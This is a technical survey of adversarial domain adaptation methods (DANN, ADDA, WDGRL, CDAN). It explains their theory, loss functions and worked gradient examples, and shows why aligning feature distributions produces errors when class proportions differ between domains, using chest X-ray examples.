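# Adversarial domain adaptation (DANN, ADDA, WDGRL) and its failure when label distributions shift

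## Source data, target data and the ways they can differ

Domain adaptation is the problem of training a model in one setting for use in another. The source domain supplies labelled training data. The target domain is where the model will be used, and in the unsupervised form of the problem it supplies only unlabelled inputs. In adversarial domain adaptation, one network learns to classify the source examples while a second learns to distinguish source examples from target examples. Training adjusts the first network's internal features until the second can no longer tell the domains apart. The standard forms are DANN (domain-adversarial neural networks), ADDA (adversarial discriminative domain adaptation) and WDGRL (Wasserstein distance guided representation learning). All three can lose accuracy when the classes occur in different proportions in the two domains, and sometimes they perform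 worse than a model trained without adaptation.

Medical diagnosis is a natural example of label shift. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a hypothetical pneumonia detector built in August from chest X-rays, 0.1% of which show the disease. In January the same detector flags 5% of patients, so the patient population must have changed. The true rate may well be above 5%, because a detector trained when pneumonia was so rare will probably miss doubtful cases.

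Data from different hospitals can differ in more than how common a disease is. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of them at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% at Indiana University. They scored their networks by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient receives a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A network trained at NIH had an AUC of 0.750 on new NIH patients and 0.695 at Mount Sinai. A network trained at Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.802 there and 0.717 at NIH. Prevalence alone cannot explain these drops, because AUC does not depend on the proportion of patients who are ill. The hospitals also differed in other ways. Mount Sinai's patients were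 16 years older on average, different software had extracted the diagnoses from the radiologists' reports, and another network could identify the hospital from the image alone more than 99.9% of the time.

### Two factorisations and the kinds of shift

Write x for the input and y for its class. The joint distribution p(x,y) gives the probability of every combination of the two, and it factors in two ways:

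p(x,y) = p(y) p(x|y) = p(x) p(y|x)

The joint distribution of inputs and labels, p(x, y), can be written as a product in two ways. The first, p(y)p(x|y), multiplies the class proportions by the distribution of inputs within each class. The second, p(x)p(y|x), multiplies the distribution of inputs by the labelling rule, which gives the probability of each class for a given input. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) derives the simple kinds of shift by changing one factor and holding the other fixed.

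Covariate shift is a change in the input distribution p(x) with p(y|x) fixed. Label shift is a change in the class proportions p(y) with p(x|y) fixed. Conditional shift is a change in p(x|y), and in its pure form p(y) stays fixed. In joint shift, both p(y) and p(x|y) change. Relaxed label shift is a milder form of joint shift in which p(y) may change freely but p(x|y) changes only moderately.

The invented example below illustrates each of these with numbers. An X-ray either has a shadow on the lung or is clear, and the patient is either ill or healthy. The counts are per 1,000 patients. The "best rule" is the most accurate one for the hospital in that row. The "source rule" is the best rule for the source hospital, which is to classify a patient as ill if there is a shadow and healthy otherwise.

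| Hospital | Ill: shadow / clear | Healthy: shadow / clear | Share ill | Shadow among ill / healthy | Ill among shadow / clear | Accuracy of source rule / best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 120 / 80 | 80 / 720 | 20% | 60% / 10% | 60% / 10% | 84% / 84% |
| Target, covariate shift | 300 / 50 | 200 / 450 | 35% | 86% / 31% | 60% / 10% | 75% / 75% |
| Target, label shift | 480 / 320 | 20 / 180 | 80% | 60% / 10% | 96% / 64% | 66% / 80% |
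| Target, conditional shift | 180 / 20 | 320 / 480 | 20% | 90% / 40% | 36% / 4% | 66% / 80% |
| Target, joint shift | 400 / 100 | 100 / 400 | 50% | 80% / 20% | 80% / 20% | 80% / 80% |

Under covariate shift the source rule is still the best one. Its accuracy falls only because shadows, which are harder to interpret than clear films, have become more common. The share of ill patients also rises from 20% to 35%, so covariate shift can change the class proportions. Under label shift the disease looks the same on film as before, but so many patients are ill that even those with clear films are more likely ill than healthy, and the most accurate rule is to call everybody ill. The conditional shift row could describe a new scanner that produces shadows in ill and healthy patients alike.

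Half of the X-rays show a shadow in all four target hospitals. A developer with unlabelled target data sees only that figure, so no method could tell the four apart from the data, and estimating the share of ill patients requires an assumption. If the developer assumes label shift, the share q must satisfy 0.6q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.5, which gives q = 80%. If the developer assumes covariate shift, the share is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%. If the scanner has changed, the true share is 20% and both answers are wrong. Lipton and colleagues turn the first calculation into a general estimator. In place of the 0.6 and 0.1 they use a classifier's confusion matrix, the table of how often it predicts each class for members of each class. They prove that the estimate converges to the truth, but only under label shift, and state that the task is impossible without some assumption about what the domains share.

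The assumption also determines how to correct the training. Weighting each source example by p_target(x,y) / p_source(x,y) makes the source error equal the target error. Kouw and Loog show that under covariate shift p(y|x) cancels from this ratio, leaving a ratio of input probabilities, while under label shift p(x|y) cancels, leaving one importance weight per class, the class's share in the target divided by its share in the source. In the label shift row the weights are 80/20 = 4 for ill patients and 20/80 = 0.25 for healthy ones, and multiplying the source counts by them gives the target counts (120 × 4 = 480, 720 × 0.25 = 180, and so on). The correction requires every target class to occur in the source. In the conditional shift row both weights equal 1, so the correction does nothing.

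The choice between assuming label shift and covariate shift depends largely on whether the label causes the input or the input causes the label. Diseases cause symptoms, so a disease can become more or less common without its symptoms changing, and the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends the label shift assumption for such cases. *Class Probability Matching Using Kernel Methods for Label Shift Adaptation* (2023) gives the example of hospitals in two places with different disease control measures, where prevalence differs but symptoms do not. Covariate shift suits cases where the input causes the label. In an epidemic example from Lipton and colleagues, where cough is the only feature, covariate shift would require the probability of pneumonia given a cough to stay constant, but that probability rises during an outbreak.

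The categories can overlap. When the input fully determines the class, as with a legible photograph of a 7, p(y|x) is 0 or 1 in both domains, so a change in class proportions alone is both label shift and covariate shift. Most image benchmarks are close to this case, so a paper can describe its problem as covariate shift even when the class proportions differ. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) illustrates covariate shift with a dog sitting on grass in training and a dog in a raincoat in testing, but this is also a conditional shift, because the appearance of the class "dog" changes. Kouw and Loog call label shift "prior shift", and others call it "target shift". "Concept shift" usually means a change in p(y|x).

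Pure label shift and pure conditional shift are probably rare in practice. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) traces label shift to differences in disease prevalence between hospitals and conditional shift to differences in scanners and patient groups, and a move between hospitals often brings both. The three systems in the study by Zech and colleagues fit that description, as do the four centres in *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, where between 4.3% and 32.9% of patients had fluid around the lungs. The share of positive results that were correct ran from 14% to 89% across the centres. Prevalence alone would produce much of that spread, but the share of true cases detected also varied, from 69% to 91%. Under pure label shift, that share would stay constant apart from sampling noise, which is not small here because one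 centre had only 13 cases. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) cites criticism that neither pure assumption suffices for common adaptation tasks, and analyses a form of shift that contains both.

### Encoder, label classifier and source-only model

Adversarial adaptation uses an encoder, which turns an input into a feature vector (a list of numbers, often a few hundred), and a label classifier, which predicts the class from that vector. The DANN paper, *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), calls them the feature extractor and the label predictor. DANN adds a domain classifier, a network that guesses from the feature vector whether an example came from the source or the target. Alignment means making the distribution of feature vectors the same in both domains. Both factorisations also hold for features, with the feature vector z in place of x.

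A source-only model is an encoder and label classifier trained on source data without adaptation. It is the baseline that any adaptation method has to beat. Failure to beat it is a form of negative transfer, though the term has a somewhat different formal definition, proposed by Wang, Dai and colleagues in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer* (2018). As *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (2020) gives it, negative transfer occurs when an algorithm makes more errors on the target with the source data than it makes without them. The survey points out that this definition is difficult to apply to unsupervised adaptation, because without source data or target labels the algorithm has no labeled data to train on, so there is no error to compare against.

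In practice, adaptation counts as negative transfer if it leaves target accuracy below that of the source-only model. The source-only model scores 66% in the label shift row of the table, so an adapted model with 60% accuracy would show negative transfer and one with 70% would not, even though calling everybody ill scores 80%. This comparison requires target labels. Researchers can hold some back for testing, but a hospital with none cannot directly tell whether adaptation helped or hurt.

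### Two measures of difference between distributions

Alignment needs a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The literature on adversarial adaptation relies mainly on two.

The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average. For distributions P and Q, let M = (P + Q)/2. Then

JS(P,Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

where KL(P‖M), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log₂(P/M) over draws from P. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and JS runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. It also has a concrete meaning. Toss a fair coin to choose P or Q, draw one example from the chosen distribution, and show the example to somebody who did not see the coin. JS is the average amount of information, in bits, that the example gives about the coin, which is close to what a domain classifier tries to extract.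 Class proportions have a JS divergence too. Between 20% ill and 80% ill it is 0.28 bits. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) uses this quantity to prove that, when class proportions differ enough, alignment forces up the joint error, the sum of a model's source error and target error.

The Wasserstein-1 distance treats the distributions as two piles of earth and asks for the cheapest way to turn one into the other, where cost is the amount moved times the distance it travels:

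W₁(P,Q) = min over γ of the average of ‖x − x′‖

Here γ ranges over all transport plans, the ways of pairing the mass of P with the mass of Q. Equivalently, the distance is the largest possible gap between the average of f under P and its average under Q, over all functions f whose slope never exceeds 1 in size. WDGRL trains a network, called a critic, to approximate the best f, and uses it in place of an ordinary domain classifier.

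In the simplest example of how JS and W₁ differ, P puts all its probability at the point 0 and Q puts all of its probability at the point t. For any t above zero, M has half its mass at each point, so each KL term is log₂(1/½) = 1 and JS = ½ + ½ = 1, however small or large t is. The only transport plan moves all the mass a distance t, so W₁ = t. (In the second form, f(x) = −x achieves the same value.) At t = 0, both JS and W₁ are zero.

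*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) makes the same point with two parallel line segments, for which JS is log 2, or 1 bit, at every nonzero separation and W₁ equals the separation. The paper's formula for JS omits the two factors of ½ needed to get log 2; *From GAN to WGAN* (2019) includes them in the same example. In training, JS gives no direction when the distributions do not overlap, because moving them slightly closer leaves it unchanged, whereas W₁ falls steadily as they approach. A drawback of W₁ is that it depends on scale. Multiplying every feature by ten multiplies W₁ by ten and leaves JS unchanged, so Wasserstein distances from two different encoders are not directly comparable.

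### The recurring datasets

Most experiments on these methods draw on a small set of public image collections.

- MNIST has 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, written by American census workers and high school students.
- USPS has 9,298 handwritten digits that came from zip codes on American mail.
- SVHN (Street View House Numbers) has about 630,000 colour images of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers, and ones are far more common in it than nines.
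- Office-31 has about 4,100 images of 31 kinds of office object in three domains: Amazon product pictures, webcam shots and photographs from a digital SLR camera.
- Office-Home has about 15,500 images of 65 kinds of everyday object in four domains: art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs.
- VisDA has 12 object classes, with computer renderings of 3D models as the source and real photographs as the target.

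## How DANN, ADDA and WDGRL align two domains

The argument for alignment comes from the fact that a classifier's target error is at most the sum of three terms. The first is its source error, the second measures how different the two domains are, and the third is the lowest joint error that any single classifier could reach on them. Only the third requires target labels to estimate. DANN, ADDA and WDGRL all train networks to lower the first two terms, and all assume the third is small.

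### The three-term bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the inequality for any family H of two-class classifiers, such as all networks of a given shape. For every classifier h in the family,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S,T) + J

where ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the error rates of h on the source and the target. J is the best achievable joint error, the smallest value of ε_S + ε_T that any one member of H attains. (The literature usually writes it λ, but DANN uses the same letter for something else.) To find the divergence d(S,T), take two members of H and compare how often they disagree on source inputs with how often they disagree on target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest gap that any pair can produce, so it runs from 0 to 2.

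The proof takes three steps. Let h* be the classifier that attains J. On the target, the error of h is at most the error of h* plus the share of inputs on which the two disagree. That share differs between the domains by at most ½ d. On the source, h and h* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement is at most the sum of their source errors. Written out:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h*) + P_T(h ≠ h*)
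≤ ε_T(h*) + P_S(h ≠ h*) + ½ d
≤ ε_T(h*) + ε_S(h*) + ε_S(h) + ½ d

The invented X-ray hospitals from the previous section illustrate the terms of the bound. H contains the four possible rules: call every patient ill, call every patient healthy, call only patients with shadows ill, or call only patients with clear films ill. Shadows appear on 20% of films at the source and 50% at every target, so the largest gap between source and target in how often two rules disagree is 30 percentage points. The table applies the bound to the source rule, which calls patients with shadows ill.

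| Target hospital | Source error | ½ d | J | Limit on target error | Actual target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 16% | 30% | 41% | 87% | 25% |
| Label shift | 16% | 30% | 50% | 96% | 34% |
| Conditional shift | 16% | 30% | 40% | 86% | 34% |
| Joint shift | 16% | 30% | 36% | 82% | 20% |

The first two terms are the same in all four rows, so only J differs. The bound is also very loose. It holds in every row, but knowing that the error is at most 87% is of little use to a hospital. Its influence has come mostly from the approach it seems to support, which is to keep the source error low and make the domains similar.

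Ben-David and colleagues warn that when J is large, no classifier does well in both domains, so training on source data alone cannot be expected to produce a good target classifier.

The divergence is useful in practice because a domain classifier can measure it. If the best domain classifier has error e, averaged over the two domains, the divergence is 2(1 − 2e). In the X-ray example, the best classifier guesses "target" for a shadow and "source" for a clear film. This is wrong on 20% of source films and 50% of target films, so e = 35% and the divergence is 0.6, twice the 30 points in the table. A domain classifier that does no better than a coin toss gives 0, and a perfect one gives 2. For most families of classifiers, finding the best one exactly is computationally intractable, so in practice people train one in the ordinary way. An imperfect classifier makes more errors than the best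 one, so it underestimates the divergence.

In *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2006), Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues had already proved a similar bound for classifiers that work on features. They explicitly assumed that J is small. They acknowledged that one can construct problems in which a classifier matches the true labels on the source and is far from them on the target, but they believed that such cases do not arise in realistic problems when H is rich enough.

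Their experiment shows why both measurable terms, source error and divergence, matter. They trained a part-of-speech tagger, which labels each word with its grammatical function, on 100 sentences from the Wall Street Journal and tested it on biomedical abstracts. With the original features, the estimated divergence was 1.80 out of a possible 2, and the tagger mislabelled 25.3% of the words. Randomly projecting the features onto 200 dimensions cut the divergence to 0.22 but also destroyed information about grammar, and the error rose to 56.1%. A third method, structural correspondence learning, describes features by how often they occur together with features common to both domains. It reached a divergence of 0.21 while keeping the training loss low, and its error was 21.6%. The paper closed by suggesting an algorithm that would minimise source error and divergence together, as DANN does.

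Good adaptation does not require a low divergence either. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* reports a measurement on Amazon product reviews, where a classifier learns from reviews of one kind of product and judges reviews of another. Features from a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct inputs from corrupted copies, helped classifiers adapt, even though they made the product types easier to tell apart than the raw text did. This is consistent with the bound, because an upper limit on the error can rise while the error falls, but it shows that the divergence can be a poor guide to target accuracy.

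When the bound on target error applies to features, J, the lowest sum of source and target errors that a single classifier can achieve, also depends on the encoder. Training the encoder to reduce the divergence can raise J. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* gives an example in which aligning the domains raises J from 0 to 1.

### The Wasserstein version

Shen, Qu and colleagues (2017), in *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation*, proved a bound of the same shape with the Wasserstein-1 distance in place of the divergence. Their classifiers output a number between 0 and 1, and the output can change by at most K for each unit of distance between two inputs. Mathematicians call such a function K-Lipschitz. For every classifier h of this kind,

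ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + 2K · W₁(S,T) + J

The proof is the same except for one new step. If h and h* each change by at most K per unit of distance, then the size of their disagreement, |h − h*|, changes by at most 2K per unit. The average of a function with slope at most 1 can differ between the domains by at most W₁, so the average of |h − h*| can differ by at most 2K · W₁, which replaces ½ d. Shen and colleagues assume that both domains have the same labelling rule, but the proof does not need this assumption.

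The factor K offsets W₁'s dependence on scale. If an encoder halves all its features, W₁ halves, but the label classifier can double its weights to make the same predictions, so K doubles and the bound doesn't change. WDGRL's training loss includes W₁ but not K, so shrinking the features lowers the loss without lowering the bound. Shen and colleagues argue that K will not grow too large, because training normally penalizes large weights.

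They also give a version for finite samples, which adds terms that shrink as one over the square root of the number of examples. This version is theoretical rather than practical, because for 95% confidence with 100 features it requires the number of examples to exceed 20¹⁰² times an unspecified constant.

### DANN

DANN puts the first two terms of the bound into a single loss. The encoder's feature vector z goes to both the label classifier and the domain classifier. The loss is

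E = L_y − λ L_d

L_y is the label loss, the average over source examples of minus the logarithm of the probability that the label classifier gives to the correct class. L_d is the domain loss, which applies the same formula to classifying examples as source or target, averages over each domain separately and adds the two averages. λ sets the strength of adaptation. Training minimizes E over the encoder and label classifier weights and maximizes it over the domain classifier weights, which means making L_d small. The encoder and the domain classifier therefore push L_d in opposite directions.

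Raising L_d brings the two feature distributions closer in a precise sense. For a fixed encoder, the best domain classifier gives each feature vector the probability p_T(z) / (p_S(z) + p_T(z)) of coming from the target. Substituting this into the domain loss gives, in bits,

L_d = 2 − 2 JS

where JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between source and target features. The loss is 2 bits when the distributions are identical and 0 when they do not overlap. If the domain classifier stayed at its best throughout training, the encoder would be minimising JS. In practice the domain classifier improves at the same time as the encoder, so the relation holds only approximately. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* also requires the domain classifier to be at least as flexible as the label classifier, since the bound would otherwise no longer apply.

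Standard software trains networks by gradient descent, which lowers a single loss for all weights. DANN needs descent on L_d for the domain classifier and ascent for the encoder. The gradient reversal layer, which *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced, makes this possible with very little code. It sits between the encoder and the domain classifier and has no weights of its own. On the forward pass it hands the features on unchanged. On the backward pass it multiplies the gradient by −λ before the gradient reaches the encoder. The domain classifier, which lies on the other side of the layer, receives the ordinary gradient. (The later DANN paper multiplies by −1 and keeps λ in the loss. Its formula for the network with the layer in place prints a minus sign before λ where the paper's own update rules require a plus.)

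This example follows one training step in a very small network. Each X-ray is a single number x, its brightness, which the encoder multiplies by a weight w to give z = wx. The label classifier gives the probability of illness as σ(vz), and the domain classifier gives the probability of "target" as σ(uz − 2), where σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ). The weights w, v and u start at 1, and the learning rate is 0.1. The batch holds one source X-ray with x = 1, from an ill patient, and one target X-ray with x = 3, whose label is unknown.

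1. The encoder produces the features z = 1 for the source film and z = 3 for the target film.
2. The label classifier gives the source film a 73.1% probability of illness. The error signal is 0.731 − 1 = −0.269, which is also the gradient of L_y with respect to w.
3. The domain classifier gives the source film a 26.9% probability of being target and the target film 73.1%. Its error signals are 0.269 and −0.269. Multiplying each by its x and adding gives the gradient of L_d with respect to w, which is 0.269 × 1 − 0.269 × 3 = −0.538.
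4. Ordinary descent on L_d would therefore increase w and move the two features further apart. The reversal layer turns −0.538 into +0.538λ.
5. With λ = 1, the total gradient for the encoder is −0.269 + 0.538 = 0.269, and w falls from 1 to 0.973. The gap between the two features shrinks from 2 to 1.946.
6. In the same step, v rises to 1.027 and u rises to 1.054, because both classifiers follow their ordinary gradients.

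Before the step, the domain loss was 0.627, in natural logarithms. Updating u alone would have cut it to 0.600, but because the encoder also moved, it fell only to 0.613.

The same batch gives a different result early in training, because λ starts small. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* uses the schedule

λ_p = 2 / (1 + e^(−10p)) − 1

where p is the fraction of training completed. The strength is 0 at the start, 0.46 after a tenth of training, 0.85 after a quarter and 0.99 at the halfway point. At λ = 0.46 the two gradients in the example almost cancel, −0.269 + 0.249 = −0.020, so w rises slightly and the features move a little further apart. The label loss thus shapes the features first, and alignment takes over once the domain classifier has learned enough to give a useful signal. The schedule applies only to the encoder. The domain classifier trains at full strength throughout.

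In the paper's image experiments, each batch of 128 was half source and half target examples. The domain classifier was a small fully connected network, and the learning rate fell from 0.01 to about 0.0017 during training.

Choosing λ is difficult because measuring accuracy on the target requires labels. For its smaller experiments, the DANN paper uses reverse validation. An adapted model labels the target examples, and the same algorithm then trains a second model on those predicted labels, adapting from target to source. The score is the second model's error on held-out source examples, whose true labels are known. This doubles the training needed for each setting, and the paper did no such search for its deep image networks.

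The paper illustrates alignment with a toy problem. The source consists of two interlocking crescents with 150 points in each class, and the target is a fresh sample of the same shape, rotated by 35 degrees and without labels. An ordinary network with 15 hidden neurons classified the source accurately but misclassified part of the target, while DANN classified every point in both correctly. Each hidden neuron corresponds to a line across the plane, and in the ordinary network many of those lines followed the rotation and so helped to distinguish the domains. In DANN, these lines disappeared. The target also has 150 points per class, so differing class proportions played no part.

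### ADDA

ADDA separates the steps that DANN runs together, and it gives each domain its own encoder. Tzeng, Saenko and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation*, train it in this order:

1. Train a source encoder and a label classifier on the labelled source data. The result is exactly a source-only model.
2. Copy the source encoder to make the starting point of a target encoder, and freeze the original. Train a domain classifier to distinguish the source encoder's features from the target encoder's features. At the same time, train the target encoder to make its features look like source features.
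3. To classify a target image, pass it through the target encoder and then through the label classifier from the first step, which has not changed.

Let D(z) be the domain classifier's probability that z comes from the source. The domain classifier minimises the usual domain loss, but the target encoder does not maximise it. Instead it minimises the average of −log D(z) over target examples. This is the loss the domain classifier would have on the target examples if each of them carried the label "source", hence the name inverted labels. (The paper's formula lists both encoders under this step, but its text and its diagram keep the source encoder fixed.)

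With the same two films and weights as before, the domain classifier gives the target film a 26.9% probability of being source. With inverted labels, the error signal for that film is 0.731, instead of the 0.269 it would be with the reversal layer, so the gradient for the target encoder's weight is 0.731 × 3 = 2.19. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight falls from 1 to 0.78 and the target feature moves from 3 to 2.34. The source feature stays at 1.

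Inverted labels suit ADDA because only one of the two distributions moves. Tzeng and colleagues explain that when both move, training can oscillate because, once the features coincide, the domain classifier can reverse its predictions and the encoder then has to adjust to them. ADDA freezes the source encoder, so the target features have a fixed distribution to match, much as the generator in a generative adversarial network learns to match a fixed collection of real images. *Learning GANs and Ensembles Using Discrepancy* (2019) describes this step as minimising the Jensen-Shannon divergence between source and target features. That description is exact for the loss DANN uses. Inverted labels have the same solution but give different gradients during training.

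ADDA's separate encoders avoid the instability that can arise when one encoder has to process two kinds of image with the same weights. However, a shared encoder learns from source labels throughout training, while ADDA's target encoder sees no labels in the second step. Only its starting weights link each target class to the matching source class. Tzeng and colleagues acknowledge that without careful initialisation the target encoder may quickly learn a degenerate solution. Their hardest test moved from colour photographs to depth images of 19 kinds of object. Three classes had no correctly classified target images before adaptation, and adaptation did not recover them.

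The 2006 bound assumes a single set of features and a common labelling rule for both domains, but ADDA gives each domain its own encoder. The 2010 version allows each domain its own labelling rule, so it covers ADDA if we treat the two sets of features as the inputs. J then depends on where the target encoder places each class, which ADDA's second step does not directly control.

### WDGRL

WDGRL returns to a single shared encoder but replaces the domain classifier with a critic, a network that gives each feature vector a score, with no upper or lower limit, instead of a probability. The critic f approximates the slope-limited function that attains the Wasserstein distance, and its loss is

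L_wd = (average of f over source features) − (average of f over target features)

Training makes L_wd as large as possible with respect to the critic's weights. Without a limit on the slope, the critic could double its scores and double the gap for ever. The original Wasserstein GAN held the slope down by clipping the critic's weights to a fixed range, but this can waste the critic's capacity and make gradients vanish or explode. WDGRL adds a gradient penalty instead:

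L_grad = (‖∇f(ĥ)‖ − 1)²

which grows as the slope at a feature vector ĥ moves away from 1. The points ĥ are the source features, the target features and random points on the straight lines between pairs of them. The critic maximises L_wd − γ L_grad, and Shen and colleagues set γ to 10.

Each training batch has an inner loop and an outer step:

1. The encoder computes the features of 32 source examples and 32 target examples.
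2. The critic takes five gradient steps on L_wd − γ L_grad while the encoder stays fixed.
3. The label classifier takes one step on the label loss, and the encoder takes one step on L_y + λ L_wd.

The encoder's step leaves out the gradient penalty because the penalty only constrains the critic. The published pseudocode also leaves out λ in this step, although the paper's objective includes it. *Domain adaptation in application to gravitational lens finding* (2024) applies WDGRL with the same inner loop and treats the number of critic steps as a setting. Shen and colleagues note that the loop makes WDGRL slower than DANN.

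The two films have features 1 and 3, so the true Wasserstein distance is 2. Suppose the critic has the form f(z) = −az. Then L_wd = −a + 3a = 2a, and the critic maximises 2a − 10(a − 1)². The maximum is at a = 1.1, which gives an estimated distance of 2.2. The estimate is too high because the penalty is soft and lets the slope exceed 1. For two single points at a distance W, the slope is 1 + W/20, so the estimate is 10% too high at a distance of 2 and twice the true value at a distance of 20. The critic still moves the encoder in the right direction, but the effective strength of adaptation grows with the distance. For the two films, the encoder's gradient is 2.2 from the critic and −0.269 from the label loss, so one update with λ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1 lowers the weight w from 1 to 0.81.

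### The three methods compared

The main argument for WDGRL over DANN is that its encoder can still learn when the source and target features do not overlap. Without overlap, a good domain classifier is almost certain about every example. If it gives a target feature a 99.99% probability of being target, DANN's error signal for that feature is 0.0001, and the encoder hardly moves. ADDA's inverted labels give a signal of 0.9999 for the same feature. In WDGRL, the signal at the critic's output is always 1 in size, and the gradient penalty keeps the critic's slope near 1, so the encoder receives a usable gradient however far apart the domains are.

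Shen and colleagues illustrate the problem with an artificial dataset of 2,000 points per domain. The domain classifier separated the domains well, its loss fell nearly to zero, and DANN failed to classify the target data, while WDGRL succeeded. They call the experiment restrictive because they had to design the data to produce this situation. It shows that DANN can fail in this way but gives little evidence of how often that happens with real features. They also claim an advantage over ADDA, but their derivation doesn't show one because it uses DANN's loss, and their benchmark comparisons included DANN but not ADDA.

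| | DANN | ADDA | WDGRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoders | One, shared | Two; the target encoder starts as a copy of the source encoder, which then stays frozen | One, shared |
| Second network | Domain classifier, outputs a probability | Domain classifier, outputs a probability | Critic, outputs an unlimited score |
| Loss for the second network | Cross-entropy on the domain labels | Cross-entropy on the domain labels | Gap between average scores, with a gradient penalty |
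| Loss that aligns the features | The domain loss with its sign reversed | The domain loss with inverted labels, on target examples only | The estimated Wasserstein distance |
| Order of training | Everything together | Source model first, then the target encoder and domain classifier | Several critic steps, then one step for the encoder and label classifier, in every batch |
| Source labels during alignment | Yes | No | Yes |
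| When features do not overlap | Gradient can vanish | Gradient stays strong at the domain classifier's output | Gradient stays usable at any distance |

The losses differ, but each compares the source features as a whole with the target features as a whole. None includes the class proportions of either domain, and none requires an ill patient's film from the target domain to have features close to those of ill patients' films from the source domain.

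### CDAN: adding the class predictions

Features in a classification problem usually form several clusters, one for each class, and a method that aligns only the overall distributions may match a source cluster with the wrong target cluster. Long, Cao and colleagues (2017) tried to prevent this in *Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation*. Their conditional domain adversarial network (CDAN) modifies DANN by giving the domain classifier the label classifier's predicted class probabilities g along with the feature vector f.

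The features f and class probabilities g enter the domain classifier as an outer product, f ⊗ g, which multiplies every feature by every class probability. Suppose an X-ray has the features (2, 5) and the label classifier gives 90% to "ill" and 10% to "healthy". The outer product is (1.8, 4.5) for ill and (0.2, 0.5) for healthy. A simpler method would put f and g side by side as (2, 5, 0.9, 0.1). Long and colleagues argue that the average of such a vector contains only the average features and average predictions, while the average of the outer product contains separate information about the features of each class. A flexible domain classifier could in principle learn the products from the simpler input, but this input was unsuccessful when they tried it on two Office-31 tasks.

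With 256 features and the 31 classes of Office-31, the outer product has 7,936 entries. When it has more than 4,096, CDAN uses a random approximation. Two fixed random matrices turn f and g into vectors of equal length, shorter than the outer product, and the domain classifier receives their element-by-element product. Inner products between these element-by-element products equal, on average, those between the full outer products.

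Unreliable predictions can mislead the domain classifier, so a variant called CDAN+E gives more weight to examples with confident predictions. Each example's weight in the domain loss is 1 + e^(−H(g)), where H(g) = −Σ g_c log g_c is the entropy of the prediction. The weight is 2 for a fully confident prediction, where H = 0, and 1 + 1/C for a prediction spread evenly over C classes, which is 1.03 for 31 classes. Even the most uncertain examples therefore get about half the weight of fully confident ones, and confident predictions get a high weight even when they are wrong.

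Training otherwise resembles DANN's and uses the same schedule for λ, but the label classifier now also receives gradients from the domain loss through g. Long and colleagues' error bound has the same three terms, including J, but the middle term is a divergence between the joint distributions of features and predictions. Their best variant beat DANN and ADDA on Office-31, and researchers still adopt the method. *Learning from imperfect quantum data via unsupervised domain adaptation with classical shadows* (2026) applies the entropy-weighted form to quantum data, and *Device Invariance using Domain Adaptation on Acoustic Scene Classification* (2026) uses CDAN to transfer a sound classifier between recording devices. The reason given in both papers is that CDAN aligns the domains better than DANN.

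The mathematics only partly supports that. The label classifier computes g from f, so the outer product f ⊗ g contains no information that f lacks. Summing its blocks over the classes recovers f, since the probabilities in g sum to 1. An ideal domain classifier would therefore do as well with f alone as with f ⊗ g, and if the feature distributions match perfectly, the outer products match too, even when target patients are in the wrong cluster. Without the entropy weights, any gain from CDAN must come from making the task easier for a domain classifier of limited size and from changing how training proceeds.

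The outer product doesn't remove the class proportions from the problem either. Long and colleagues write its average, for true labels, as a list of the average features of each class, but each entry should also be multiplied by the class's share of the domain. If a feature averages 5 among ill patients in both hospitals, and 20% of patients are ill at the source and 80% at the target, the entry for "ill" is 1 at the source and 4 at the target. The domain classifier can use this difference to tell the hospitals apart even though ill patients look the same in both, and the adversarial loss then pushes the encoder and the label classifier to remove the difference.

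## Proofs that alignment forces errors when class proportions differ

If alignment succeeds completely, the label classifier receives the same distribution of features from both domains, so it predicts each class at the same rate in both. If a class is more common in the target, a classifier that is accurate on the source must therefore misclassify some target examples. *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (Wu et al., 2019) gives a short proof of this that applies to DANN, ADDA and WDGRL.

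### Two classes

Take a problem with two classes, and let ρ_S and ρ_T be the shares of the positive class in the source and the target. Suppose that the model makes no errors on the source and that the source and target features have exactly the same distribution. Then

ε_T ≥ |ρ_S − ρ_T|

The proof takes three steps:

1. A label classifier that makes no source errors calls a source example positive exactly when it is positive. It therefore calls a share ρ_S of the source positive.
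2. The classifier's answer depends only on the feature vector. The feature vectors have the same distribution in both domains, so it also calls a share ρ_S of the target positive.
3. The true share of positives in the target is ρ_T. A correct answer adds the same amount to the number of predicted positives and the number of true positives, so only errors can make the two numbers differ, and each error changes the difference by one. A gap of |ρ_S − ρ_T| therefore requires at least that share of errors.

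The last step uses the fact that the average of |h(z) − y| is at least the absolute value of the average of h(z) − y, where h(z) is the prediction and y is the true label, each 0 or 1.

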